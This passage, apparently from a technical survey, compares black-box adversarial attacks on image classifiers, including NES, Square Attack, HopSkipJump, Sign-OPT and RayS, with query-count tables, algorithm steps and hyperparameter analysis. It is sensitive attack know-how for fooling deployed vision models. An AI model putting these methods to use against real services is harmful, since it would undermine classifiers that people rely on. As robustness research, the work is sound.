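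Counting each failure as 10,000 queries widens the gap further, to an average over all images of about 1,780 queries for SimBA and 680 for the Square Attack. This is unfair to SimBA, because an attacker can see when its perturbation has reached the radius and stop there. If each failure instead counts as 940 queries, as in the example with a step of 0.2, SimBA's average falls to about 630, slightly below the Square Attack's 680. SimBA still has 18 times as many failures.

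The median over all images is a fairer way to compare NES with the Square Attack, since the different query limits don't affect it here. NES fooled just over half the images within 2,000 queries, so its median over all images is close to the query counts of its slowest successes. It must be between about 1,040 and 2,000, because the successes couldn't have averaged 1,078 queries with a lower median. The Square Attack's median is about 170, so NES needs between 6 and 12 times as many queries for a typical image.

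NES and the Square Attack have both been tested on Inception v3 with an l-infinity radius of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The NES figures come from Moon and colleagues, and the rest from Andriushchenko and colleagues. Bandits adds priors to gradient estimation, and SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient, by flipping groups of pixels together.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
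|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 900 |
| Bandits | 96.6% | 957 | 218 |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |

NES uses the most queries and the Square Attack the fewest. NES's mean query count is 8.4 times the Square Attack's, and its median is 37.5 times as high. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the means over all images are about 3,300 for NES and 226 for the Square Attack, and the ratio of the means rises to almost 15.

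The two teams used Inception v3 from different software libraries, with different weights. Both teams ran Bandits and got similar results. Moon and colleagues measured a success rate of 94.9% and a mean of 1,030 queries, compared with 96.6% and 957 in the table. The difference in weights therefore can't explain a ratio of 8.

On ResNet-50 at the same radius, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared five attacks, which did not include NES or SimBA. Bandits needed the most queries on average, with a mean of 727 and a success rate of 98.6%. The Square Attack averaged 73 queries, about a tenth as many, and succeeded on every image.

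#### Spread between attacks and between models

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the same five l-infinity attacks on three networks, which allows a partial comparison of how much the algorithm and the model affect the query count. On VGG-16, the easiest network to attack, the Square Attack averaged 31 queries, compared with 73 on ResNet-50 and 197 on Inception v3. Its count therefore varied by a factor of up to 6.4 between networks. The largest factor was 2.4 for Bandits and between 2 and 5 for the other three attacks.

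Switching attacks on the same network changed the query count by a factor of 5 on Inception v3, 10 on ResNet-50 and 13 on VGG-16. The attack mattered more than the network in this comparison, but all three networks are undefended classifiers. Differences between models would probably be larger if the comparison included adversarially trained ones.

The radius also has a large effect on the query count. When Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced the l-infinity radius on ResNet-50 from about 13 brightness steps to 4, the Square Attack's mean rose from 73 to 652 queries, while its success rate fell only from 100% to 99.7%.

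#### Targeted attacks

In targeted attacks on Inception v3, with an l-infinity radius of 0.05 and a limit of 100,000 queries, NES needed a mean of 16,284 queries and succeeded on 99.7% of images. The Square Attack needed a mean of 4,584 and succeeded on all of them. The NES mean is 3.6 times as high, less than half the ratio for untargeted attacks. The Square Attack needs a different F for targeted attacks, based on the target class's probability. With the original F, the strongest competing class keeps changing, and Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that successive changes to the image then cancel each other.

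The Square Attack no longer has a clear lead for targeted attacks under an l2 radius of 5. This test used 200 images and a limit of 60,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean, successes only | Mean, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 75.5% | 20,489 | about 30,200 |
| SimBA | 74.5% | 30,576 | about 38,100 |
| Square Attack | 66.5% | 19,794 | about 33,300 |

The last column counts each failure as 60,000 queries. The Square Attack has the lowest mean over its successes but failed most often, and Bandits uses the fewest queries over all images. The best attack on a given network can therefore depend on the goal.

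### BlackboxBench's comparison on ResNet-50

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the papers use different code, images and limits. Zheng and colleagues built BlackboxBench to remove these differences. Its query-based attacks differ only in the part that defines each attack. They all run through the same four blocks of code, which choose a starting image, query the model, generate a change and check whether to accept it.

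BlackboxBench contains 16 score-based attacks in three groups. The random-search group includes SimBA and the Square Attack, and the gradient-estimation group includes NES, Bandits and SignHunter. The attacks in the combination group also use surrogate models.

For ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues use 1,000 images, one from each class. The radii are 0.03 in l-infinity and 3 in l2, both smaller than in the Square Attack paper, so that paper's query counts aren't directly comparable with BlackboxBench's. The query limit is 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, because most targeted attacks would not fool a single image within 10,000. The target for each image is the class in the middle of the model's ranking. They take each attack's settings from its original paper where possible and search for reasonable ones otherwise.

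On ResNet-50, Square Attack was the best of the random-search attacks, and SignHunter was the best gradient estimator. MCG, which trains a generator of adversarial images on surrogate models and adapts it to the target, performed best overall. PRGF, which uses a surrogate's gradient to guide its estimate of the target's gradient, did nearly as well.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the l-infinity radius. At one brightness step, the Square Attack and MCG had the highest success rate, 31%. At 32 brightness steps, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other attack succeeded on all of them. Since the other attacks found adversarial examples for every image within the same radius and query limit, NES's failures on the remaining 21% were due to the attack alone.

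### What has overtaken these attacks

NES, SimBA and the Square Attack were each competitive when they were published, between 2018 and 2020, but attackers who have surrogate models now need far fewer queries. The method in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) builds each adversarial image on a group of surrogates and uses the target's outputs only to adjust the weight of each surrogate. It fooled ImageNet classifiers on over 99% of images with one or two queries each in untargeted attacks, and on over 90% with about three in targeted attacks. The untargeted query count is around a thousand times lower than the mean of 1,660 for NES on Inception v3, although the attacker also starts with much more information.

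Such low counts may be a best case. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark of attacks that use groups of surrogates, found that earlier tests had been too optimistic because they neglected both the choice of surrogates and the use of targets trained to resist attacks. It also found that refining adversarial images with queries to the target brought little or no benefit over transferring them unrefined. If so, the count for these attacks depends mostly on how closely the surrogates resemble the target, and hardly at all on how well the attack searches.

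## Decision-based attacks on one model: HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT

Decision-based attacks start from an image that the model misclassifies and move it towards the original. They differ mainly in how they use the labels the model returns.

The Boundary Attack takes a random walk and keeps only the steps that leave the image misclassified. Each step moves the current image a short way in a random direction, at a constant distance from the original, and then slightly closer to the original. A rejected step uses a query and leaves the image unchanged, even though the returned label shows that the boundary lies in that direction. Chen and colleagues, who designed HopSkipJump, identified this waste as one reason the Boundary Attack needs so many queries.

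### HopSkipJump: estimating which way the boundary faces

HopSkipJump learns from correct labels as well as wrong ones. It uses them to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction that points straight across the boundary into the region where the label is wrong. One iteration has four steps:

1. **Binary search.** Query the midpoint between the current image, which has a wrong label, and the original. Keep the half of the segment that contains the boundary, and repeat until the segment is very short. Its wrongly labelled end is the boundary point x.
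2. **Probes.** Draw B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length one, and query x + δuᵢ for each. Record φᵢ = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct.
3. **Normal.** Add up the directions, weighted by their labels: **n̂ = Σ (φᵢ − φ̄) · uᵢ**, where φ̄ is the average of the φᵢ. Scale the result to length one.
4. **Step.** Move x along n̂ by a distance ξ and query the result. If the label is correct, halve ξ and try again until it is wrong.

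The next iteration begins with a binary search between this new image and the original.

Subtracting φ̄ matters when the probes fall unevenly on the two sides of the decision boundary. If 80 of 100 probes get a wrong label, φ̄ is 0.6, so each of those 80 has weight 0.4 and each of the other 20 has weight −1.6. Without the subtraction, the 80 directions would add a lot of random noise to the sum.

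The binary search has to be precise because each probe has a length of only δ = D/d, where D is the distance from the original at the start of the search and d is the number of values in the image. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the normal, so a typical probe moves only about δ/√d towards or away from the boundary. If x were further from the boundary than that, nearly all the probes would get the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore continue the search until the segment is shorter than D·d^(−3/2), which equals δ/√d.

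#### Queries in one iteration

For a 224 by 224 colour image (d = 150,528), shrinking a segment to d^(−3/2) of its length takes 26 halvings, at one query each. The l-infinity version shrinks it to d^(−2) of its length and needs 35 queries. Iteration t uses 100√t probes by default, and the step takes one query if the first length tried works.

The first l2 iteration therefore takes about 127 queries and the tenth about 343. At this rate, HopSkipJump completes 5 iterations in 1,000 queries, 16 in 5,000 and 42 in 20,000. Any extra queries for shortening the steps or searching for a starting image would reduce these iteration counts.

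#### Why a poor estimate is enough

The estimated normal is nearly perpendicular to the true one. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derived the average squared cosine for an estimate that uses only the signs of n slopes in perpendicular directions:

**average cos² = (1/d) · (1 + (2/π)(n − 1))**

With 100 probes, the cosine is about 0.021. NES, which uses scores, covers only 50 directions with 100 queries and gets a cosine of about 0.018. A label is therefore about as useful as a score for estimating a direction at the boundary.

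An invented example shows how such a weak estimate can still help. Suppose the boundary is flat and passes 1 unit from the original, and the attack has reached a boundary point 40 units from the original. HopSkipJump's first step is as long as the current distance, so it moves 40 units along n̂. With a cosine of 0.02, the image ends up 0.8 units past the boundary and about 57 units from the original. The straight line back to the original crosses the boundary 1/1.8 of the way out, so one iteration has reduced the distance from 40 to about 31.

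Each iteration reduces the distance by less as the attack gets closer. Suppose the distance is 10 in the fifth iteration, when the attack uses 224 probes. The step is about 4.5 units long but ends only 0.14 units past the boundary, and the distance falls to 9.6. Later iterations need a better estimate to make progress, so Chen and colleagues increase the number of probes to reduce the estimate's variance.

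They also proved that, with the true gradient and suitable step sizes, the method converges to a point where the line from the original input is perpendicular to the boundary. The nearest boundary point has this property, but so does any other boundary point that is closer to the original than the boundary points around it.

### Sign-OPT: minimising the distance along a direction

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, search over directions instead of images. For a direction v, they define g(v) as the distance from the original x to the decision boundary along v:

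**g(v) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λ·v/‖v‖ has a wrong label**

The direction with the smallest g(v) gives the smallest adversarial perturbation. The earlier Opt Attack also minimises g, but estimates each slope from the difference between two values of g. Measuring g takes a binary search of tens of queries, so at 20 queries per search, 200 slopes would take about 4,000 queries.

Sign-OPT finds only the sign of each slope, which takes one query. The attack already knows g(v). To test a random change u, it tilts the direction slightly to v + εu, where ε is a small number, and queries the image at the old distance along the new direction:

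**x + g(v) · (v + εu)/‖v + εu‖**

If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction and the sign is −1. If the label is correct, the boundary is further away and the sign is +1. The attack repeats this for Q random changes, averages them weighted by their signs, and moves v the opposite way:

**ĝ = (1/Q) · Σ sign(g(v + εuᵢ) − g(v)) · uᵢ,  v ← v − ηĝ**

Cheng and colleagues set Q to 200, so one iteration takes 200 queries for the signs. It also needs a search for the step size η and a binary search to measure g along the new direction. If these searches took four measurements of g at 20 queries each, an iteration would take 280 queries, and 4,000 queries would allow 14 iterations. HopSkipJump completes 13 iterations with the same number of queries.

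Both attacks use one query per probe to learn which side of the decision boundary the probe is on. HopSkipJump places its probes around a boundary point, while Sign-OPT places them on a sphere that is centered on the original input and passes through the boundary point.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a variant, SVM-OPT, which replaces the average with the shortest vector that agrees with all 200 signs. It performed almost the same as Sign-OPT for every norm, goal and dataset they tried, so the simple average probably loses little of the information in the signs.

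### RayS and ADBA: comparing directions without a gradient

Chen (2020), in *RayS*, replaced this continuous search with a discrete one. In RayS, a direction is a pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each value in the image. A perturbation of size r along the pattern changes every value by exactly r, up or down. The attack looks for the pattern along which the boundary is nearest:

1. Take the best pattern so far and flip all the signs in one block of values.
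2. Query the new pattern at the best distance so far. If the label is correct, the boundary is further away along this pattern, so drop it.
3. If the label is wrong, run a binary search to find the new, shorter distance, and keep the pattern.

The first block is the whole image. RayS then tries each half, each quarter and so on. Rejecting a pattern takes only one query. Trying every block at every level from 1, 2 and 4 blocks up to 512 takes 1,023 queries plus the binary searches, and the smallest blocks each contain about 294 of the image's 150,528 values.

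Sign patterns suit the l-infinity norm because it limits only the largest change to any value. Changing every value by the full radius gives the largest possible l2 length, which is 19.4 at a radius of 0.05. Sign-OPT draws random directions with normally distributed entries, and the largest of 150,528 such entries is typically about 4.5 times their root-mean-square size. Scaled to the same radius, such a perturbation has an l2 length of only about 4.3. An l2 limit removes the advantage of sign patterns, because changing every value equally uses up length on pixels that hardly affect the label.

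HopSkipJump's l-infinity version gets some of the same benefit. It steps along the signs of n̂ instead of n̂ itself. When it moves the image back to the boundary, it clips the largest changes instead of shrinking every change in proportion.

ADBA (2025), short for Approximation Decision Boundary Approach, reduces the number of queries needed to choose between two directions. It queries both directions at the same trial distance. If only one gives a wrong label, the attack keeps that direction because its boundary is nearer. If both do, the attack tries a shorter distance, and if neither does, a longer one. Measuring both boundary distances to within a thousandth of the starting interval would take two binary searches of 10 queries each.

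The best trial distance is the median of the distances that are still possible. If the two boundary distances are independent, exactly one of the two directions succeeds at that distance half the time, so the comparison takes two rounds on average, or four queries instead of 20. The attack picks the better direction without learning either distance exactly.

### ARS-OPT: adding momentum

Xu and colleagues introduced ARS-OPT in December 2025. It keeps Sign-OPT's function g and its one-query signs but changes how the attack uses each estimate. Sign-OPT takes a step and then forgets the earlier estimates. ARS-OPT also maintains a second vector, m, which accumulates them. Each iteration has three steps:

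1. Mix the two vectors to get a lookahead direction, **w = (1 − α)v + αm**.
2. Estimate the gradient of g at w, using signs from random probes.
3. Update v with a small step from w, and update m with a much larger multiple of the same estimate.

The larger multiple corrects for how little of the gradient the probes capture. With 200 probes on a 224 by 224 image, the estimate contains on average about 1/1,179 of the true gradient, so the update to m multiplies the estimate by 1,179. Each update is still very noisy, but the updates are right on average, and m combines many of them.

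For an idealised version of the attack, Xu and colleagues proved that the gap to the best distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, so it has a single valley. Real decision boundaries have many valleys, so the proof doesn't guarantee a better result on a real network.

### Distances on one ImageNet network

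Xu and colleagues ran these attacks on a Swin Transformer, an image classifier built on attention instead of convolution, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the mean l2 distance for untargeted attacks. GeoDA treats the boundary near the image as almost flat, and SurFree uses geometry to choose trial directions without estimating a gradient.

| Attack | 2,000 queries | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
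|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 45.86 | 27.32 | 17.92 | 13.50 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 53.40 | 26.41 | 16.93 | 12.41 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 41.91 | 20.04 | 12.76 | 9.26 | 7.21 |
| GeoDA | 36.92 | 28.03 | 24.54 | 21.59 | 19.12 |
| SurFree | 34.28 | 23.58 | 18.37 | 15.18 | 13.06 |

The attacks' ranking by distance changes with the number of queries. SurFree and GeoDA have the smallest distances at 2,000 queries and the largest at 10,000. Sign-OPT is last at 2,000 and second at 10,000. ARS-OPT is third at 2,000 and first from 4,000 onwards.

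Interpolating between the columns gives the number of queries at which each attack's mean distance falls to a chosen radius. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful within a radius of √(0.001·d), which is 12.3 for this network and equivalent to changing each value by about 8 brightness steps. Radii of 20 and 30 correspond to about 13 and 20 steps.

| Attack | Radius 30 | Radius 20 | Radius 12.3 |
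|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3,700 | 5,600 | 8,900 |
| Sign-OPT | 3,700 | 5,400 | 8,100 |
| ARS-OPT | 3,100 | 4,000 | 6,300 |
| GeoDA | 3,600 | 9,300 | over 10,000 |
| SurFree | 2,800 | 5,400 | over 10,000 |

The slowest attack needs 1.3 times as many queries as the fastest at a radius of 30, and 2.3 times as many at a radius of 20. No attack in the table brings its mean distance down to 5, the usual l2 radius on ImageNet, within 10,000 queries. These figures come from mean distances, so they are only a rough guide to the query count for a typical image.

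The advantage of momentum also depends on the network. On Inception-v4, a convolutional network, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries onwards, with a mean distance of 9.30 against 8.79 at 10,000. Xu and colleagues got their best results from versions of ARS-OPT that add a prior, either by searching a smaller space or by using surrogate models.

Longer runs can change the attacks' ranking again. Cheng and colleagues measured each attack's success rate on 100 images, using ResNet-50 and an l2 radius of 3. Guessing Smart is a version of the Boundary Attack that favours certain kinds of perturbation.

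| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 | 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 16.6% | 41.6% |
| Opt Attack | 2% | 14% | 34% |
| Guessing Smart | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Sign-OPT | 8% | 50% | 90% |

Guessing Smart leads at 4,000 queries but doesn't improve after that. Sign-OPT needs a median of about 30,000 queries at this radius, while the other three attacks fail on more than half the images even after 160,000. Stopping the experiment at 4,000 queries would have reversed the ranking of the two best attacks.

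### How the norm changes the order

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump against the Boundary Attack and the Opt Attack under both norms, on the same 100 images and the same ResNet-50. These are the median l-infinity distances for untargeted attacks:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| Opt Attack | 0.287 | 0.271 | 0.248 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

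HopSkipJump does best under both norms, but the order of the other two attacks depends on the norm. At 5,000 queries, the Opt Attack's l2 distance is less than half the Boundary Attack's, but its l-infinity distance is larger. At an l-infinity radius of 0.05, the median query count is between 1,000 and 5,000 for HopSkipJump and between 5,000 and 20,000 for the Boundary Attack. The Opt Attack makes little progress under l-infinity in 20,000 queries, probably because it measures distance along straight rays whose entries differ in size.

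Zheng and colleagues include 13 decision-based attacks in BlackboxBench. On ResNet-50, at the same radii as their score-based tests, CISA had the highest success rate and the lowest mean query count for both norms and both goals. CISA starts from an adversarial image built on a surrogate model, so it uses more information than HopSkipJump or RayS.

RayS was the best of the random-search attacks, which use neither surrogates nor gradient estimates. Zheng and colleagues also sorted the images by the number of queries that untargeted l-infinity attacks needed. The results fell into two separate groups, and the random-search attacks needed fewer queries than the attacks that estimate gradients.

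They then tracked the mean squared change to the image as the number of queries grew, again for untargeted l-infinity attacks. RayS and SFA, which flips the signs of randomly chosen values, reached small perturbations with few queries. Three attacks built on HopSkipJump's framework also did well. The Opt Attack and Sign-OPT still had large perturbations after many queries.

This agrees with the survey of 164 black-box attacks by Suya and colleagues, who found that attacks that estimate gradients tend to be better at making the perturbation small, while gradient-free attacks tend to be better at a fixed radius, especially in l-infinity.

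However, in untargeted attacks on Inception v3, Suya and colleagues found that an attack based on Bayesian optimisation succeeded on more images than RayS at low query numbers. This attack fits a statistical model to all the answers so far and uses it to choose the next query. The model becomes very slow and uses a great deal of memory as the answers accumulate, so they stopped the attack at 1,000 queries and let RayS run to 10,000. RayS was clearly better when they measured computing time instead of queries.

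### Why papers disagree about HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT

Different experiments rank HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT differently:

| Source | Target | Norm and goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and handwritten-digit networks | l2, both goals | Similar overall; HopSkipJump slightly faster early on, Sign-OPT sometimes closer in the end |
| Xu and colleagues | Inception-v4 | l2, untargeted | HopSkipJump ahead at 2,000 queries, Sign-OPT from 4,000 |
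| Xu and colleagues | Inception-v4 | l2, targeted | Sign-OPT ahead throughout |
| Xu and colleagues | Swin Transformer | l2, untargeted | HopSkipJump ahead at 2,000 queries, Sign-OPT from 4,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | Swin Transformer | l2, targeted | Sign-OPT ahead up to 4,000 queries, HopSkipJump from 6,000 |
| Zheng and colleagues | ResNet-50 | l-infinity, untargeted | Attacks built on HopSkipJump do well, Sign-OPT does poorly |

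The norm explains the last row fairly well. HopSkipJump has an update designed for l-infinity, and BlackboxBench runs most attacks under both norms, including some designed for only one.

Results for untargeted l2 attacks mostly agree that HopSkipJump is faster at first and Sign-OPT then overtakes it. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to HopSkipJump's gradient estimate, which is right on average but has a larger variance. The way each attack divides its queries may also contribute, since HopSkipJump uses few queries in its early iterations, while Sign-OPT first tests 100 random directions to find a good one and then uses at least 200 queries per iteration.

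The targeted results on the Swin Transformer are harder to explain. Sign-OPT's mean distance falls quickly to 25.27 at 10,000 queries but only to 19.95 at 20,000, compared with 12.75 for HopSkipJump and 6.96 for ARS-OPT. Xu and colleagues gave every attack the same starting image, so the starting point can't explain the difference. Sign-OPT may have become stuck in dips in the boundary, which Xu and colleagues think momentum makes less likely.

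#### Comparing results across papers

When Xu and colleagues ran both attacks on the same images, Sign-OPT had the smaller mean distance in untargeted attacks on both networks at 10,000 queries. Comparing the original papers instead makes HopSkipJump appear to need at most a sixth as many queries. Chen and colleagues reported that HopSkipJump brought half the images within an l2 distance of 2.30 on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries. In Cheng and colleagues' test, Sign-OPT needed 30,000 queries to bring half the images within 3.

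The Boundary Attack's results suggest that the difference comes largely from the experiments. Both teams ran it on a pretrained ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet images. Chen and colleagues found half the images within 2.71 after 20,000 queries, but Cheng and colleagues found only 16.6% within 3 after 30,000.

The starting images probably account for part of this gap. Chen and colleagues mixed random noise into the original image and increased it gradually until the label changed, so their attacks started fairly close to the original. In Cheng and colleagues' test, the Boundary Attack's average distance was still 210 after 4,000 queries, more than ten times the length of the largest perturbation allowed by an l-infinity radius of 0.05.

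The two papers may also have used different code and settings. Whatever the cause, the same algorithm gave very different results on the same type of network, and the gap was large enough to reverse the ranking of two other attacks.

### The cost of losing the scores

In the 2018 tests by Ilyas and colleagues, removing access to the model's scores multiplied the median query count by more than 200. The gap is much smaller for later attacks under an l2 limit. At a radius of 5 on ResNet-50, the Square Attack's median is 170 queries, while HopSkipJump's is between 1,000 and 5,000, about 6 to 29 times as high.

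The gap is wider in l-infinity. At a radius of 0.05, the Square Attack's median is 11 queries and HopSkipJump's is over 1,000, at least 90 times as many. These comparisons combine results from different papers and sets of images. A stronger decision-based attack such as RayS would probably narrow the l-infinity gap.

Decision-based attacks probably need more queries than score-based attacks mainly because of where they can measure. With scores, an attacker can estimate the slope at the original image, close to where a successful perturbation has to end up. Labels are useful only at the decision boundary, and the first boundary point may be dozens of units from the original image. The attack then has to move back toward the image in steps, estimating a new normal to the boundary at each one. Direction estimates are probably a smaller factor, since labels at the boundary are about as informative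 as scores.

The gap between label-only attacks and attacks with full scores is even wider for targeted attacks. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only targeted attack succeeds on about 20% of images within 10,000 queries, while targeted attacks with full scores succeed on nearly all of them. The 20% shouldn't be applied to untargeted attacks, which can reach much smaller distances with the same number of queries. In Chen and colleagues' results, HopSkipJump's median l-infinity distance on ImageNet after 5,000 queries was 0.219 for targeted attacks and 0.017 for untargeted ones.

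Existing attacks gain little from a partial score. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to a service that returns only the top label and its score. Their version succeeded on over 30% of images in targeted attacks and clearly beat an earlier version of NES for the same setting. However, SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better than their attack for most query counts. They conclude that attacks for this setting are underdeveloped, since an attacker with more information should never do worse.

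Label-only attacks can find very small perturbations given enough queries. On ResNet-50, Sign-OPT reached an average l2 distance of 1.21 after 160,000 queries. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which uses the network's gradients to minimise the perturbation, averaged 1.51 in the same test.

RayS has also exposed weaknesses that gradient-based attacks missed. Chen found that several defences reported to have high robust accuracy were up to 28 percentage points less accurate under RayS than under white-box PGD. The PGD results had therefore overstated these models' robustness, even though PGD had more information about them.

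## Step sizes, probe sizes and other settings

An attack's settings can change its query count as much as the choice of algorithm can. Some settings hardly matter, but a bad value for another can make an otherwise successful attack fail on nine images out of ten.

### Probe size

Hayes (2018), in *A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, varied only the probe size of an attack that runs PGD with an estimated gradient. Hayes tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-like images from a 2017 competition, with an l-infinity radius of 0.05 and a limit of one million queries. The target for each image was the class with the lowest predicted probability.

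Hayes measured slopes in two ways. The two-sided estimate is the one that NES uses, with two queries per direction. The one-sided estimate compares every shifted image with the unshifted one, which nearly halves the queries. Hayes also tried three kinds of random direction. These are the median query counts:

| Estimate | Values in each random direction | Probe 0.01 | Probe 0.001 | Probe 0.0001 |
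|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | Normally distributed (NES) | 14,815 | 17,723 | 20,222 |
| Two-sided | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 13,719 | 18,564 | 19,635 |
| Two-sided | Either −1 or 1 | 14,586 | 17,442 | 19,916 |
| One-sided | Either −1 or 1 | 50,206 | 23,816 | 10,244 |

Every two-sided attack succeeded on all the images. The one-sided attack succeeded on 9.88% of them with a probe of 0.01, 91.59% with 0.001 and 99.89% with 0.0001. The kind of random direction made little difference, at most 8% at any probe size.

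The table understates the effect of the probe size on the one-sided attack. With a probe of 0.01, the attack failed on over 90% of images, so the median of 50,206 must cover only the successes. The median over all images was the limit of one million queries, about 100 times the median at 0.0001.

#### Why a large one-sided probe fails

The score F curves, so the change in F over a distance doesn't give its slope exactly. Let g be the true gradient, u the random direction, σ the probe size and c(u) the curvature of F along u. The two estimates of the slope are approximately:

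**One-sided: g·u + (σ/2)·c(u)**

**Two-sided: g·u**

The curvature cancels only in the two-sided estimate, so the one-sided estimate has an error that grows with σ. When the entries of the probe direction are −1 or 1, a probe size of 0.01 moves a 299 by 299 pixel color image an l2 distance of 5.2, which is more than the usual l2 radius for a whole attack.

This error biases each slope but not the gradient estimate as a whole. It is the same for u and −u, and the attack is equally likely to draw either, so over enough directions the errors cancel. With a limited number of directions they remain as random noise. In a space with so many dimensions, the curvature along one random direction is probably close to the curvature along another. If b is the error divided by the typical size of the true slope g·u, the average squared cosine between the estimate and the gradient becomes

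**average cos² ≈ (n/d) / (1 + b²)**

where n is the number of directions and d the number of values in the image. The attack therefore needs about 1 + b² times as many directions as it would without the error. Because b is proportional to σ, a probe 10 times as long multiplies b² by 100.

Hayes gives no explanation, but the numbers fit this one well. Without the curvature error, a one-sided attack should need half as many queries as a two-sided one, or 8,721 at a probe of 0.001. It needed 23,816, which is 2.7 times as many, so b² is about 1.7. Dividing b² by 100 gives a prediction of about 10,100 queries at 0.0001, and Hayes measured 10,244. Multiplying b² by 100 gives about 1.3 million at 0.01, which is above the query limit, and most of those runs failed.

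A very small probe works well only if the target reports precise scores. If a service rounds scores to whole percentages, a shift of 0.0001 will usually leave the reported score unchanged, so the query gives the attack no information. Rounding causes a larger error in the estimated slope as the probe shrinks, while curvature causes a larger error as the probe lengthens. The best one-sided probe is therefore an intermediate size that depends on both the target and the attack.

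The two-sided attacks did slightly better with longer probes, needing 14,000 to 15,000 queries at a probe size of 0.01 and about 20,000 at 0.0001. A longer probe measures the average slope over a wider region, which may better predict the effect of the attack's large steps. Rounding is a less likely cause because it would have hurt the one-sided attack more, and that attack did best with the shortest probe.

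### Step sizes in the Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack has two step sizes, η for the random sideways step and τ for the step towards the original image. Both are measured as a fraction of the current distance to that image. The suggested value in the attack's original code is 0.01 for both. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, changed η to 0.05 and τ to 0.002 for runs of up to 15,000 queries. They found that more steps kept the wrong label and that the attack got stuck less often.

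A simplified case shows why the change helps. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and passes at distance r from the original, and the attack is on the boundary at distance D. The step towards the original pushes the image back across the boundary unless the sideways step has first moved it far enough into the wrongly labelled region. A random sideways step moves the image across the boundary by about z·ηD/√d, where z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The new image keeps its wrong label if

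**z > √d · (r/D) · (τ/η + η/2)**

The term η/2 appears because the attack pulls the image back to its old distance after the sideways step. For a 299 by 299 image, √d is 518. With r = 1 and D = 40, z must exceed 13 under the original settings, which practically never happens. Under Brunner and colleagues' settings, z must exceed 0.84, which happens about one time in five.

The best settings also change during the run. With the new settings, the chance of success falls to about one in 20 at a distance of 20, and below one in 2,000 at a distance of 10, so the attack needs a rule for adjusting its step sizes. The original rule adjusts them according to how often recent steps succeeded, but Brunner and colleagues found these statistics too noisy in short runs, and the rule made the attack worse. Their own rule shrinks both steps after each consecutive failure and restores them after a success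 or after 50 failures. They note that after about 10,000 queries, the attack returns to large steps too often, which wastes queries.

With these settings, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 33% of images in targeted attacks on Inception v3 within 15,000 queries. Brunner and colleagues thought this was better than earlier papers had reported. They weren't sure whether the settings or the starting images explained the difference, and they didn't test the two separately.

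### Sweeping the settings

Moon and colleagues varied three of the five main settings of Bandits, the gradient-estimation attack with built-in priors, in untargeted attacks on ImageNet. They tried probe sizes of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and values of 0.1, 1 and 10 for the exploration setting, which controls how far the attack strays from its current gradient estimate. They also tried 25, 50 and 100 for the tile size, the width of the blocks of pixels that share one gradient value. They compared the results with their own attack, which shifts whole blocks of pixels by plus or minus the full radius and then splits the blocks into smaller ones. For this attack they varied only the initial block size, trying 32, 64 and 128 pixels.

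Moon and colleagues' attack kept a high success rate at all three block sizes, while the success rate and mean query count of Bandits varied much more. They think this sensitivity is a general weakness of gradient-estimation attacks, which have only enough queries for a rough estimate of the step direction.

Moon and colleagues tested Bandits more harshly than their own attack. They tried 27 combinations of settings for Bandits and three for theirs. Two of the Bandits settings changed by a factor of 100, while the block size in their attack changed by a factor of four, so some spread in the results was inevitable. They describe the block size as their attack's only setting, but they fixed two others in advance, including the number of blocks it handles at a time.

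The settings they used for Bandits also show that a good value for one problem can transfer badly to another. The learning rate for its gradient guess was 100 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, 1 for targeted attacks on ImageNet and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The momentum of NES mattered less. When they tried 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in targeted attacks, the mean query count ranged only from 16,284 to 16,977.

#### The Square Attack's patch size

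The Square Attack has one main setting, the fraction of the image that its first squares cover. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried ten values between 0.0125 and 0.4 on ResNet-50 at an l-infinity radius of 0.05. The attack succeeded on every image at every value, and the mean stayed below 140 queries and the median below 20. The mean was 73 at their chosen value of 0.05, so a poor choice within this range at most roughly doubles it. The l2 version was just as stable between 0.05 and 0.4 and slightly worse below that.

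*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) similarly found only a small gain from changing the original schedule for shrinking the squares. Changing several squares at once barely reduced the failure rate but significantly raised the mean query count.

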